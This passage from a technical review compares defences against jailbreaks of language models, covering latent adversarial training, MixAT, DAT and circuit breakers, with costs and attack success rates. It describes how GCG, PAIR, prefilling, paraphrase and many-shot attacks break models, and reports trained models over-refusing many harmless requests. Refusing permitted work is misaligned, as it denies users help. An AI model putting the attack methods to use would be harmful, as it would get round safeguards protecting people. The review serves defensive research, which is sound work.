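which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped. A further loss on ordinary conversations, with no attack present, preserves its usefulness. For Llama 2 that loss rewarded good answers. For Llama 3 it penalized any difference from the original model's predictions, which the researchers found generally worked better.

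In earlier, untargeted latent adversarial training, the attack only pushed the model away from the right answer. The targeted version here also pushes it toward a particular harmful answer. In a comparison on Llama 3, the untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

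The attack changes four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own limit. The researchers settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers by trial and error, after finding that several layers usually worked better than one. Only the positions of the prompt's tokens change and not those of the answer, because the attack and the training use different answers. In the jailbreak experiments, they attacked the embeddings as well as the hidden layers. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rates in percent were:

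| Attack | Original | Refusal training, no attacks | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (an older text search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of a chatbot complying. The middle column shows that refusal training without any attacks cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, most of the way to the final figure, although it made PAIR more successful. This result differs from CAPO's ablation, but the experiments used different data, losses and starting models, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that the inner loop's share of the improvement varies a lot, so a developer should measure it against good refusal training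 and not only against the original model.

Against the original Llama 2 7B, PAIR succeeded on 17.7% of requests, GCG on 16.8% and prefilling on 27.7%. Training with attacks on the embeddings alone reduced these rates to 3.0%, 1.9% and 4.3%, and R2D2 reduced them to 6.5%, 0.7% and 7.3%. Adding the latent attacks gave the best robustness on average, and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the safety and ability measures. Training with embedding attacks had already left little room for improvement, so the Llama 2 results are weak evidence that hidden layers are a better place to attack than embeddings.

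The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. When Sheshadri and colleagues regraded the same experiments with HarmBench's judge, which counts more answers as harmful, PAIR's success rate on the embedding-trained Llama 2 rose from 3.0% to 17.7%. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The researchers could still jailbreak their best Llama 3 model by hand, using an ordinary conversational pretext.

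Little of this is settled. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues used the $-\log(1-p)$ form of the away loss, although Xhonneux and colleagues had been unable to use it to get a model that was both robust and useful.

### How much cheaper it is

Estimates of the saving over R2D2 range from 36 times to more than 700 times, and most of them are correct for what they count:

| What is compared with R2D2 | Unit | Saving |
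|---|---|---|
| One attack in CAT or CAPO | 20 passes against 2,570 | 128.5 times |
| A whole CAPO run | 552,960 passes against 165.6 million | 299 times |
| A whole CAT run | 234,000 passes against 165.6 million | 708 times |
| One update in CAT or CAPO | 3.2 seconds against 1,568 on one A100 | 490 times |
| A whole run with latent attacks | passes | 729 times |
| A whole run with latent attacks | GPU-hours | about 36 times |

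Attacks in CAT and CAPO take the same amount of computation, but CAT appears to save more overall because it trains on fewer of them. Over a full run, R2D2 trains on 64,000 attacked examples by Xhonneux and colleagues' count, CAPO on 23,040 (360 updates of 64) and CAT on 6,240 (780 updates of 8, with ordinary conversations filling the rest of each batch). Dividing each method's total passes by its number of attacked examples gives about 2,588 for R2D2, 24 for CAPO and 37.5 for CAT. R2D2 thus uses 108 times as many passes per attacked example as CAPO and 69 times as many as CAT. The rest of the saving comes from stopping sooner.

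R2D2's total is also based on the longer run of 2,000 updates. The original run of 500 updates took about 10.3 million passes, about 19 times as many as CAPO and about 44 times as many as CAT.

Counting operations instead of passes lowers the saving from 299 to about 200 times for CAPO, from 708 to about 470 for CAT, and from 729 to perhaps 490 for latent training. This correction, a factor of 1.5, explains only a small part of the 20-fold difference between 729 and 36.

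Most of the remainder probably comes from R2D2's ability to run many passes at once. The 512 candidates in a GCG step are independent, so they can be run in parallel, but the steps of a continuous attack must run in order because each one starts where the last one ended. An R2D2 refresh has five sequential rounds of search, and a CAT attack has ten sequential steps. Both methods also spend time on work unrelated to the attack, such as training on ordinary conversations, which brings the ratio of their total times closer to one.

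The timings by Xhonneux and colleagues don't show the same shrinkage. One CAT update makes 276 times fewer passes than one R2D2 update but took 490 times less time. A single A100 may not have had the memory to test many candidates at once, in which case R2D2 would have lost its main advantage. An R2D2 update also covers 256 examples and a CAT update only 64, so CAT is about 122 times faster per example. CAPO makes five times as many passes per update as CAT but took the same 3.2 seconds, so the number of passes is a poor guide to time even between two closely related methods.

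The figure of 36 deserves the most weight because one team ran both methods to completion and compared their processor time. The ratio depends on their code and machines, though, and another team could easily get 100. It is more certain that training against internal attacks takes little time in absolute terms. Sheshadri and colleagues needed under 96 GPU-hours for R2D2, so their ratio implies less than three GPU-hours for latent training. CAT took about 42 minutes in its original form, and Fu and Wang report 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and under 6 minutes for one with 2 billion. A developer can try dozens of settings in the time one R2D2 run takes, which is useful because Sheshadri and colleagues found latent training sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

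### Why the robustness carries over to text

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the attacks used in training have almost nothing in common, as inputs, with the attacks that people type. A ball around a token's embedding with a radius of 5% to 10% of the embedding's length is very unlikely to contain another token's embedding. Two embeddings of similar length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times the radius. A typical jailbreak also adds tokens, sometimes hundreds, which the continuous attack can't do.

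One possible answer is that both kinds of attack succeed only if the model's later layers produce a harmful answer, and training under continuous attacks may weaken the parts of the model that produce it. Sheshadri and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that latent attacks help remove the internal mechanisms behind the unwanted behavior. They say that their results support it but do not confirm it, and they did not examine the mechanisms themselves.

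Xhonneux and colleagues measured how well versions of Gemma 2B resisted a continuous attack and how well the same versions resisted GCG, and found a correlation of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.0075. They concluded that continuous attacks could be a reliable proxy for text attacks. But the correlation must rest on only four models, because with four data points the p-value of a correlation is exactly one minus its size, and $1-0.9925=0.0075$. All four appear to be the same model trained by the same method with balls of different sizes. One end of that range also seems to be a model that scored zero on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model that can no longer answer anything resists every attack, and one such extreme point can produce a high correlation when there are only four.

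A much larger test gave a weaker but more believable figure. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 models with a combination of six text attacks, using 727 attack prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They then checked whether faster tests could have predicted the results. The success rates of attacks on the embeddings and of the text attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87. The embedding attacks took 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for the full set of text attacks.

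Plain requests with no attack ranked the models even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This undercuts the idea that continuous attacks have a special connection to text attacks. Some models are more robust than others in general, and many different tests detect this. A correlation across models also can't show that training against one kind of attack causes resistance to another, and CAPO's ablation is better evidence for that.

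Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation. They analyze a much simpler system that performs in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The weights $w$ change from one prompt to the next, and the model never sees them. It has to predict the label of one more list, $x_q$. An embedding matrix $W$ first transforms each $x_i$. During training, the attacker changes the embeddings $Wx_i$ by up to $\epsilon$ each. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ of the original lists $x_i$ by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a jailbreak that adds $M$ tokens to the end of a prompt. The theorem limits the error under this second attack:

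$$\text{error}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the matrix $W$ stretches its input in each independent direction, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Since $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, training with a larger ball lowers the limit on the damage that an attack on the original inputs can do.

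In the trained model's formula, training under attack adds a term proportional to $\epsilon^2$ in every direction of a matrix that the model in effect divides by. Statisticians add the same kind of term in ridge regression to limit how much noise affects a model. The term makes the model respond less strongly to its examples, so a change to either the input or the embedding moves the prediction less. If something similar happens in a real language model, training against small internal changes could weaken text attacks.

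However, the damping also applies to clean examples, so the prediction shrinks toward zero for every query as $\epsilon$ grows. An attack can't change the output of a model that always predicts zero, and the model's error is a constant, which the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ at the end of the theorem covers. Such a model therefore satisfies the theorem, even though it is equivalent to a chatbot that refuses everything. The singular values also come from the trained matrix and might grow with $\epsilon$, in which case the limit need not fall.

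The proof needs strong assumptions. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that combines information from different tokens in a language model. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the parameters start from specially chosen values, the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, and training minimizes a simpler quantity that is always at least as large as the true loss. Fu and Wang defend the comparison with real models by noting that looking up a token is also a matrix multiplication, with the token written as a list that has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token is then a change of length $\sqrt{2}$, and the theorem allows any $\rho$. This fairly answers the complaint that text attacks are not small changes. But if the attacker changes 20 of 100 examples by that amount, $M\rho^2/N^2$ is only 0.004. Ignoring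 the unknown constants, the attack raises the limit by less than half a percent, whereas a 20-token jailbreak can turn a refusal into full compliance.

Fu and Wang also tested the theory on real models. It implies that a model should be more robust if its embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values, so they added a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT. The new version was more robust than CAT on Llama 2. On Vicuna, it was less robust but kept more of the model's usefulness. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because the new version also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5. When Fu and Wang varied only the strength of the penalty, they were surprised that it made little difference.

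The evidence for the more basic prediction, that a larger ball gives a more robust model, is confusing. In the main text, Xhonneux and colleagues say that larger balls made Gemma more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they report the opposite, that GCG attacks became easier and the MMLU score rose as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1.

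## Cheaper and broader variants

Continuous attacks greatly reduced the compute needed for adversarial training, but many of the resulting models could still be jailbroken by rewording requests. Researchers have since tried to make models robust to more kinds of attacks with about the same compute. Others have tried to reduce the compute further by training fewer parameters or dropping the inner loop.

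### When any one attack counts

The *MIXAT* researchers used their at-least-one rate to compare several versions of Zephyr 7B under seven attacks. The table gives success rates in percent of 40 harmful requests, for four of the attacks and for all seven together:

| Version of Zephyr 7B | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
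| Original | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 65 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 |
| CAT, released model | 40 | 42.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| CAT, retrained | 25 | 55 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Latent training, first version | 62.5 | 85 | 45 | 80 | 97.5 |
| Latent training, second version | 30 | 27.5 | 20 | 15 | 52.5 |
| Training on paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
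| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The model trained on paraphrases stops nearly all paraphrases but fails on 77.5% of requests overall, the same share as R2D2. Different attacks tend to break different requests, so attacks with moderate success rates can together break a large share. The seven attacks on the released CAT model together broke 70% of requests. They would have broken 83% if they had succeeded independently, so they overlap only a little more than they would by chance.

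The figures for CAT and latent training are uncertain. When the researchers generated new attacks against the same CAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, and then on 55%. On a larger set of 240 requests, without the GCG attack, the rate was 56.2%.

The second version of latent training rewards good answers on ordinary text, whereas the first penalizes changed predictions. It scored 52.5%, but the model lost most of its general knowledge. The researchers had trouble tuning latent training. On Llama 3 8B, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had an at-least-one rate of 40%, but a model retrained with their public code had 67.5%. Some of latent training's apparent weakness therefore probably comes from the difficulty of running someone else's method.

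### Attacks centered on paraphrases

Mixed adversarial training (MixAT), the method that *MIXAT* introduces, combines CAT's continuous attack with a cheap text attack. For the text attack, another language model rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. This takes no search, and generating all the paraphrases for a training run costs less than a dollar. The set of attacks that MixAT trains against is

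$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\big\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\big\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is a small change to the embeddings. For each batch, the program chooses at random whether to start from paraphrases or from plain requests, with equal probability by default. It then runs the continuous attack from that starting point and trains on the usual three-part loss.

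CAT searches only a small ball around a plain request, which never includes a reworded version of it. MixAT centers the ball on a paraphrase and starts the continuous attack there. This works better than training on paraphrases and continuous attacks in separate batches. The researchers tested both methods at nine shares of paraphrases, from 10% to 90%, and the at-least-one rate averaged about 14% for MixAT and 38% for separate batches. These averages are better evidence for the combination than any single pair of models, because rates at individual settings vary by 10 points or more.

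At the default setting, the main results give 15% for MixAT on Zephyr, although the text of the paper mentions 12.5%, a difference of one request. Three fresh rounds of attacks gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. On the 240 requests without GCG, the rate was 6.7%. The method also worked on larger models:

| Model | Original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15 |
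| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

When the researchers generated all the attacks against the original model before training began, the at-least-one rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. A developer who skips the repeated inner loop to save compute therefore loses much of the benefit.

MixAT cost about $11 on Zephyr, compared with $20 for CAT on the same two processors. It was cheaper because it ran for 300 steps and CAT ran for 760, not because of the paraphrases. Each MixAT step took longer, about 48 seconds compared with about 32 for CAT. When CAT was stopped at 300 steps, its at-least-one rate was 75%, not much worse than after the full run, so CAT could have saved the same money by stopping early.

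These dollar figures depend heavily on the set-up. CAT took more than 13 GPU-hours here, but Xhonneux and colleagues' published timings come to about 42 minutes on one processor. The method doesn't explain a gap that large.

### The price of the last few points

GCG remained the most successful attack on MixAT's Zephyr model, so the researchers added some GCG attacks to the training. These made up 10% of the harmful examples, and each search ran for 100 steps instead of the 500 used in testing. Even this small share made training about 8 times as expensive. (The text of *MIXAT* also mentions a fivefold increase in time, but the listed times and costs support the higher figure.) The costs and at-least-one rates show how the price of robustness rises:

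| Model | MixAT | MixAT with GCG | Cost per point removed by MixAT | Cost per further point removed with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | $10.6, from 100% to 15% | $80.2, to 7.5% | $0.12 | $9.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | $8.3, from 90% to 25% | $64.2, to 15% | $0.13 | $5.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | $30.2, from 100% to 15% | $242.7, to 5% | $0.36 | $21.25 |

Each further percentage point cost 44 to 74 times as much as the earlier ones. Percentage points may understate the second stage's benefit, since going from 15% to 7.5% halves the number of requests that still get through. The cost per halving also rises steeply. On Zephyr, it was about $4 with MixAT alone and $70 for the next halving.

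It is uncertain whether the second stage helped on Zephyr, because the difference is three requests out of 40. Raising the share of paraphrases from 50% to 60%, without any GCG attacks, lowered the rate to 5% at no extra cost, but raising it to 70% brought the rate back up to 20%. Results improved after the second stage on all three models, though, so the GCG attacks probably help somewhat.

Testing a model can cost more than training it. The researchers estimate that running GCG on all 240 requests would take one A100 six days per model. They appear to price an A100 at about $1.50 an hour, so the test would cost over $200, roughly 20 times the $11 spent on training.

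### Training fewer weights

Most of the methods so far save memory with low-rank adapters. The developer freezes the model's original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each:

$$W=W_0+AB.$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training requires storing gradients and related quantities only for these 131,000 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up for latent training, with adapters of rank 64, 16 attack steps per update, and 500 updates.

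Adapters also let a developer adjust the strength of the defense after training. *MIXAT* multiplied the adapter by constants between 0 and 1.5. Larger values lowered both attack success and utility, and above 1 the models began to refuse too much. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility. One training run can therefore produce a range of models, whereas changing the loss weights would require a new run each time.

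Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each saves more memory and didn't hurt robustness. MixAT's at-least-one rate on compressed models was 15% whether or not training had used compression. CAT's rate was 67.5% when training used compression and 87.5% when it didn't, but its scores vary so much between tests that the gap may be partly chance.

Adapters do much less to reduce computation, because the attack still has to run through the whole model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent training. In the paper's comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, CAT trained 0.56% of the parameters but used 10% more operations per step than latent training of the full model, probably because it took ten attack steps instead of eight.

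He and colleagues reduce both parts of the cost. For the defense, they leave every weight alone and train a correction to the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents each token at a given layer. The correction to a hidden state $h$ is

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ selects a few directions in the hidden state, 64 in the experiments, and $Rh$ is the hidden state's position along them. The formula replaces this position with a learned one, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction has about 524,000 parameters at a single layer. Across the three models in the study, the method trained an average of 0.0118% of the parameters.

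The correction has to cover enough tokens. He and colleagues prove that correcting only the last token, which a classifier uses to make its decision, is insufficient, because later layers copy information to it from earlier tokens that the attack has also changed. In tests on the smallest model, widening the correction from one token to 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%. The correction worked badly when placed close to the final layer, because the attack had already spread by then.

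For the inner loop, they compute the attack on a pruned copy of the model and then apply it to the full one. They prune the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that contain about two-thirds of a language model's parameters, by removing the neurons with the lowest scores. The score of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ is

$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\left|a_{t,j}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}}\right|,$$

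where $a_{t,j}^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activity at token $t$, $\ell$ is the loss, and the outer sum runs over a small set of ordinary examples. A neuron scores highly if it is active and if changing its activity would change the loss. Those are the neurons an attack is likely to use.

Removing the lowest-scoring 25% of neurons cut the operations per training step by about 20%, and GCG's success rate against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% raised the success rate to 89%, because attacks found on the pruned copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them gave it little protection. When the researchers removed a random 25% instead of the lowest-scoring 25%, the success rate was 95%.

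Together, the two changes reduced operations per step by an average of 29.6% compared with full latent training. The saving was 41% on a model with 3 billion parameters but only 16% on the largest, with 8 billion, so bigger models may save even less. Measured time per step fell by 13% to 32%. Memory use fell much more, by 57% to 74%, so the main practical benefit may be that a developer can use a smaller or cheaper processor.

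The cheaper variant was less robust than full latent training on film reviews. GCG succeeded on 15% of examples with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 2% after full latent training, and on 33% compared with 14% with the smallest model. On a spam-detection task the cheaper variant was more robust, with GCG succeeding on 8% of examples compared with 29%.

All of these tests used classifiers, which sort a text into one of two categories, and an attack succeeded if it changed a correct decision. He and colleagues expect the savings to carry over to models that write answers, since neither change depends on the kind of output, but they leave open whether those models would be robust to jailbreaks. Their version of GCG also ran for only 10 rounds of search. The method is more immediately relevant to run-time filters, which are classifiers and are also attacked.

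### Preference training on a fixed set of jailbreaks

The cheapest approach to the inner loop is to do without it. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, collected known jailbreaks once and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of the preference training behind CAPO. DPO uses CAPO's preference measure $h$, without the attack on the embeddings. The loss is

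$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, with no target value at which training would stop pushing.

The researchers began with 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets. They applied 20 styles of jailbreak to each one, mostly using fixed templates, which produced 61,830 prompts. They set aside some styles and some topics for testing. They gave the remaining prompts to the model they wanted to protect, kept the ones that drew a harmful answer, and paired each harmful answer with a safe one from a different model. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 training pairs per model. The data is therefore adapted to each model's failures, but only once, before training starts.

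Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points on styles and topics that the models had not seen in training. After training, the most successful unseen style worked about 5% of the time. For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more data. The number of examples mattered more than the variety of attack styles or topics.

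The choice of model mattered even more. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen2.5 72B after only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found nothing in the published accounts of the two model families that explained the difference. How much a developer spends on safety training may therefore depend on choices someone else made during pretraining.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost at $3 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and $20 for those with 70 or 72 billion. These figures are for their longest runs, which used 1.6 and 10.2 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, so a run on 2,000 examples should cost less. The large models don't fit on one processor, however, so the researchers spread them over 64. The $20 also excludes the many runs needed to find good settings. Across the whole project, safety tests used about twice as much energy as 270 training runs.

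The results apply to an attacker who reuses a known kind of template. The tests included no attack that, like GCG or PAIR, searches for a weakness in the trained model, and attacks that adapt to the defense are harder to stop. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training without attacks made PAIR more successful. The results are also imprecise, because the judge agreed with people 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. A measured rate of 5% could easily be off by several points.

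*Semantic Overlays* (2026) also provides evidence against relying on stored attacks. It describes a small trained component that helps a model ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads. Its developers first trained the component on a stored bank of GCG attacks, and it learned to block those attacks but not new ones. The success rate of new attacks fell to 28% at best and then rose again. At the suggestion of the language model Claude Fable 5.1, the developers switched to a continuous attack that was recomputed at every training step. After that, the attack failed on most items, and in one late version it succeeded on 9 of 50.

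Fixed templates and fixed GCG strings are both poor training data, but templates may be less so. A GCG string exploits the details of one model at one moment, whereas a template relies on a form of request that many models handle badly, so learning to refuse it may generalize better. At $3, a fixed set of either kind seems a sensible first purchase, though it seems to offer only weak protection against a determined attacker.

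### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also dropped the inner loop, but they trained on harmful answers instead of attacks. They reason that a model's hidden layers must represent a harmful answer while the model writes it, whatever attack was used to start it. If training disrupts this representation, the developer doesn't need to anticipate the attack.

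The method compares the hidden states of the model being trained, $h_\theta$, with those of a frozen copy of the original, $h_{\theta_0}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_{\theta_0}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when the two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the model's state on harmful text away from its old direction and stops once the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the model's state on ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two count equally.

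A circuit-broken model that begins a harmful answer tends to produce nonsense or stop. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training texts and kept only the harmful answers, because a model that saw the requests would refuse and the harmful internal states would never appear.

Each example requires an ordinary training pass plus one forward pass through the frozen copy. The researchers trained low-rank adapters for 150 steps on batches of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one A100 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At $1.50 an hour, the run costs 50 cents.

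The original tests averaged the success rate over nine kinds of attack and the plain request. On Mistral 7B, this average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The training texts had to cover the right subjects, because robustness on one category of harm depended largely on how close it was to the categories used in training.

Zou and colleagues also used the same texts to train a tiny classifier that reads the model's hidden states and stops the answer when it detects harm, leaving the model unchanged. In five of the tests on Mistral, it let through 14.3% of attacks, compared with 11.2% for circuit breaking. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because the attackers did not know about it and so did not try to fool it.

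### The released models under a wider set of attacks

An at-least-one rate can only go up as testers add attacks, and each of these methods had its first tests on attacks that its own developers chose. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested versions of Llama 3 8B together, using the released models for latent training, circuit breakers and MixAT with GCG, and training CAT themselves. They used 100 harmful requests and five attacks, three of which made 1,000 or more attempts per request. The rates are in percent:

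| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Random variations in spelling and word order | Prompts sampled to fit a harmful answer | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

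The released MixAT model scored 77% here, compared with 15% in its developers' own test. Circuit breakers did about as well against GCG and PAIR as Zou and colleagues had reported, but badly against the two attacks that relied on a great many attempts. This result contradicts the claim that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack.

The at-least-one rate is a very strict measure when the number of attempts is large. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 1,024 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. A model with a rate of 90% may therefore still refuse nearly every attempt, which deters a casual user but not someone who can automate the attempts.

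Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is Hu and colleagues' own method. They argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around too few prompts, so a model can resist an elaborate attack and still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense. To get more varied prompts, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. They give it a harmful answer and have it fill in a prompt that might have produced it. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they sample 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that work best. During training, they run a 20-step continuous attack on each of these prompts. They set no effective limit on the size of the change and rely on the number of steps to restrain it.

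A short theorem supports the approach. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that might lead to harmful answers, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the sampled prompts. Then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}\big|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the largest size the loss can have and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem is correct and says little in practice, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for natural language. At $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $2M$, which holds for any two averages of such a loss.

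In the experiments, increasing the number of sampled prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the sampled-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. Training on the sampled prompts without continuous attacks left the model open to random variations, which succeeded on 88% of requests, so both the sampled prompts and the continuous attacks are necessary.

DAT's lead over the other methods comes almost entirely from one column of the table, for an attack that uses the same kind of sampled prompts DAT trains on. The test requests came from a different dataset, so DAT did not simply memorize them, but the other models had not trained on this kind of prompt. R2D2 looked similarly strong when GCG was the main test. A new kind of attack may well raise DAT's 36%, as Hu and colleagues raised MixAT's 15%.

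*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that latent training covers too narrow a range of harmful behavior. To broaden coverage, its method provokes varied harmful answers from plain requests, without choosing the answers in advance.

### Costs and results side by side

In the table below, rows without a dagger use the same 40 requests and seven attacks, so their robustness figures can be compared, allowing for differences between the models. Figures with a dagger can't be compared with those rows or with daggered figures from other studies, because the attacks, judges or units differ.

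| Method | Model size tested | Training cost | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 7 billion | $192 | 77.5% at least one |
| CAT, retrained | 7 billion | $20 | 67.5% at least one |
| Latent training | 7 billion | $8.3 | 52.5% to 97.5% at least one |
| MixAT | 7 billion | $10.6 | 15% at least one |
| MixAT with GCG | 7 billion | $80.2 | 7.5% at least one |
| MixAT | 32 billion | $52.7 | 7.5% at least one |
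| DAT | 8 and 14 billion | 100,000 sampled prompts, then 20 to 40 attack steps per harmful example† | 36% and 18% at least one† |
| Hidden-state correction with pruned copy | 1.4 to 8 billion, classifiers only | 29.6% fewer operations per step than latent training† | 15% to 33% for GCG on film reviews† |
| Preference training on fixed jailbreaks | 7 to 72 billion | $3 to $20† | 10 to 30 points lower than before, on unseen styles† |
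| Circuit breakers | 7 and 8 billion | 20 minutes on one A100† | 9.8% and 3.8% on average; 94% at least one for the larger model in the test by Hu and colleagues† |

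## Lost capability and refused harmless requests

Adversarial training with ten dollars of computing can make a small model much harder to jailbreak, but it also makes the model answer some ordinary questions worse and refuse others. The losses look small on the best-known benchmarks, but several of the trained models refuse about half or more of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Why robustness costs utility

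Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one lie $d$ apart in the model's internal representations. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse at every point within a radius $\epsilon$ of the harmful request. If $d\le\epsilon$, the harmless request is one of those points, and the model can't both refuse and answer it. If $d$ is slightly larger than $\epsilon$, the model has to switch from refusing to answering within a gap of $d-\epsilon$, which shrinks as $\epsilon$ grows. CAT, CAPO and latent training attack only harmful requests, so nothing in the adversarial part of the loss discourages refusals in the gap.

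The ball CAT uses around each word's embedding is too small to contain the embedding of a different word, so two different prompts don't overlap at the first layer. Any overlap would have to arise in later layers, where a small change to the embeddings can have a large effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this idea. Its plots of models' internal representations show harmful and harmless prompts in separate clusters, with the harmless prompts that models are most likely to refuse near the border. Those models were not necessarily adversarially trained, so the plots explain over-refusal in general.

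Xhonneux and colleagues traced the trade-off by training seven versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO. They varied the size of the ball and the setting $\beta$, which determines how far training moves the model from its original preferences. They measured utility by MMLU score and robustness by GCG loss, which is high if the harmful answer is still improbable after a GCG attack. One extreme was a robust model with no measurable utility, and the other was a model slightly more useful and less robust than the original.

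With $\beta=0.5$, the training target is a preference for refusing about 2.7 times as strong as the model had before. The target rises to about 148 times with $\beta=0.1$ and grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0 raised the GCG loss from 0.8 to 6.1 and cut the MMLU score from about 38% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options.

Changing the size of the ball had a larger effect. As the GCG loss rose from nearly 0 to 14.9, the MMLU score fell from 39% to 0. A developer can choose a size far from those that make the model useless. The fully tested CAPO version of Gemma scored 37.5% on MMLU, compared with 38.9% for the original, and GCG succeeded on it about a quarter as often as on the original.

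### Benchmarks without the chat format

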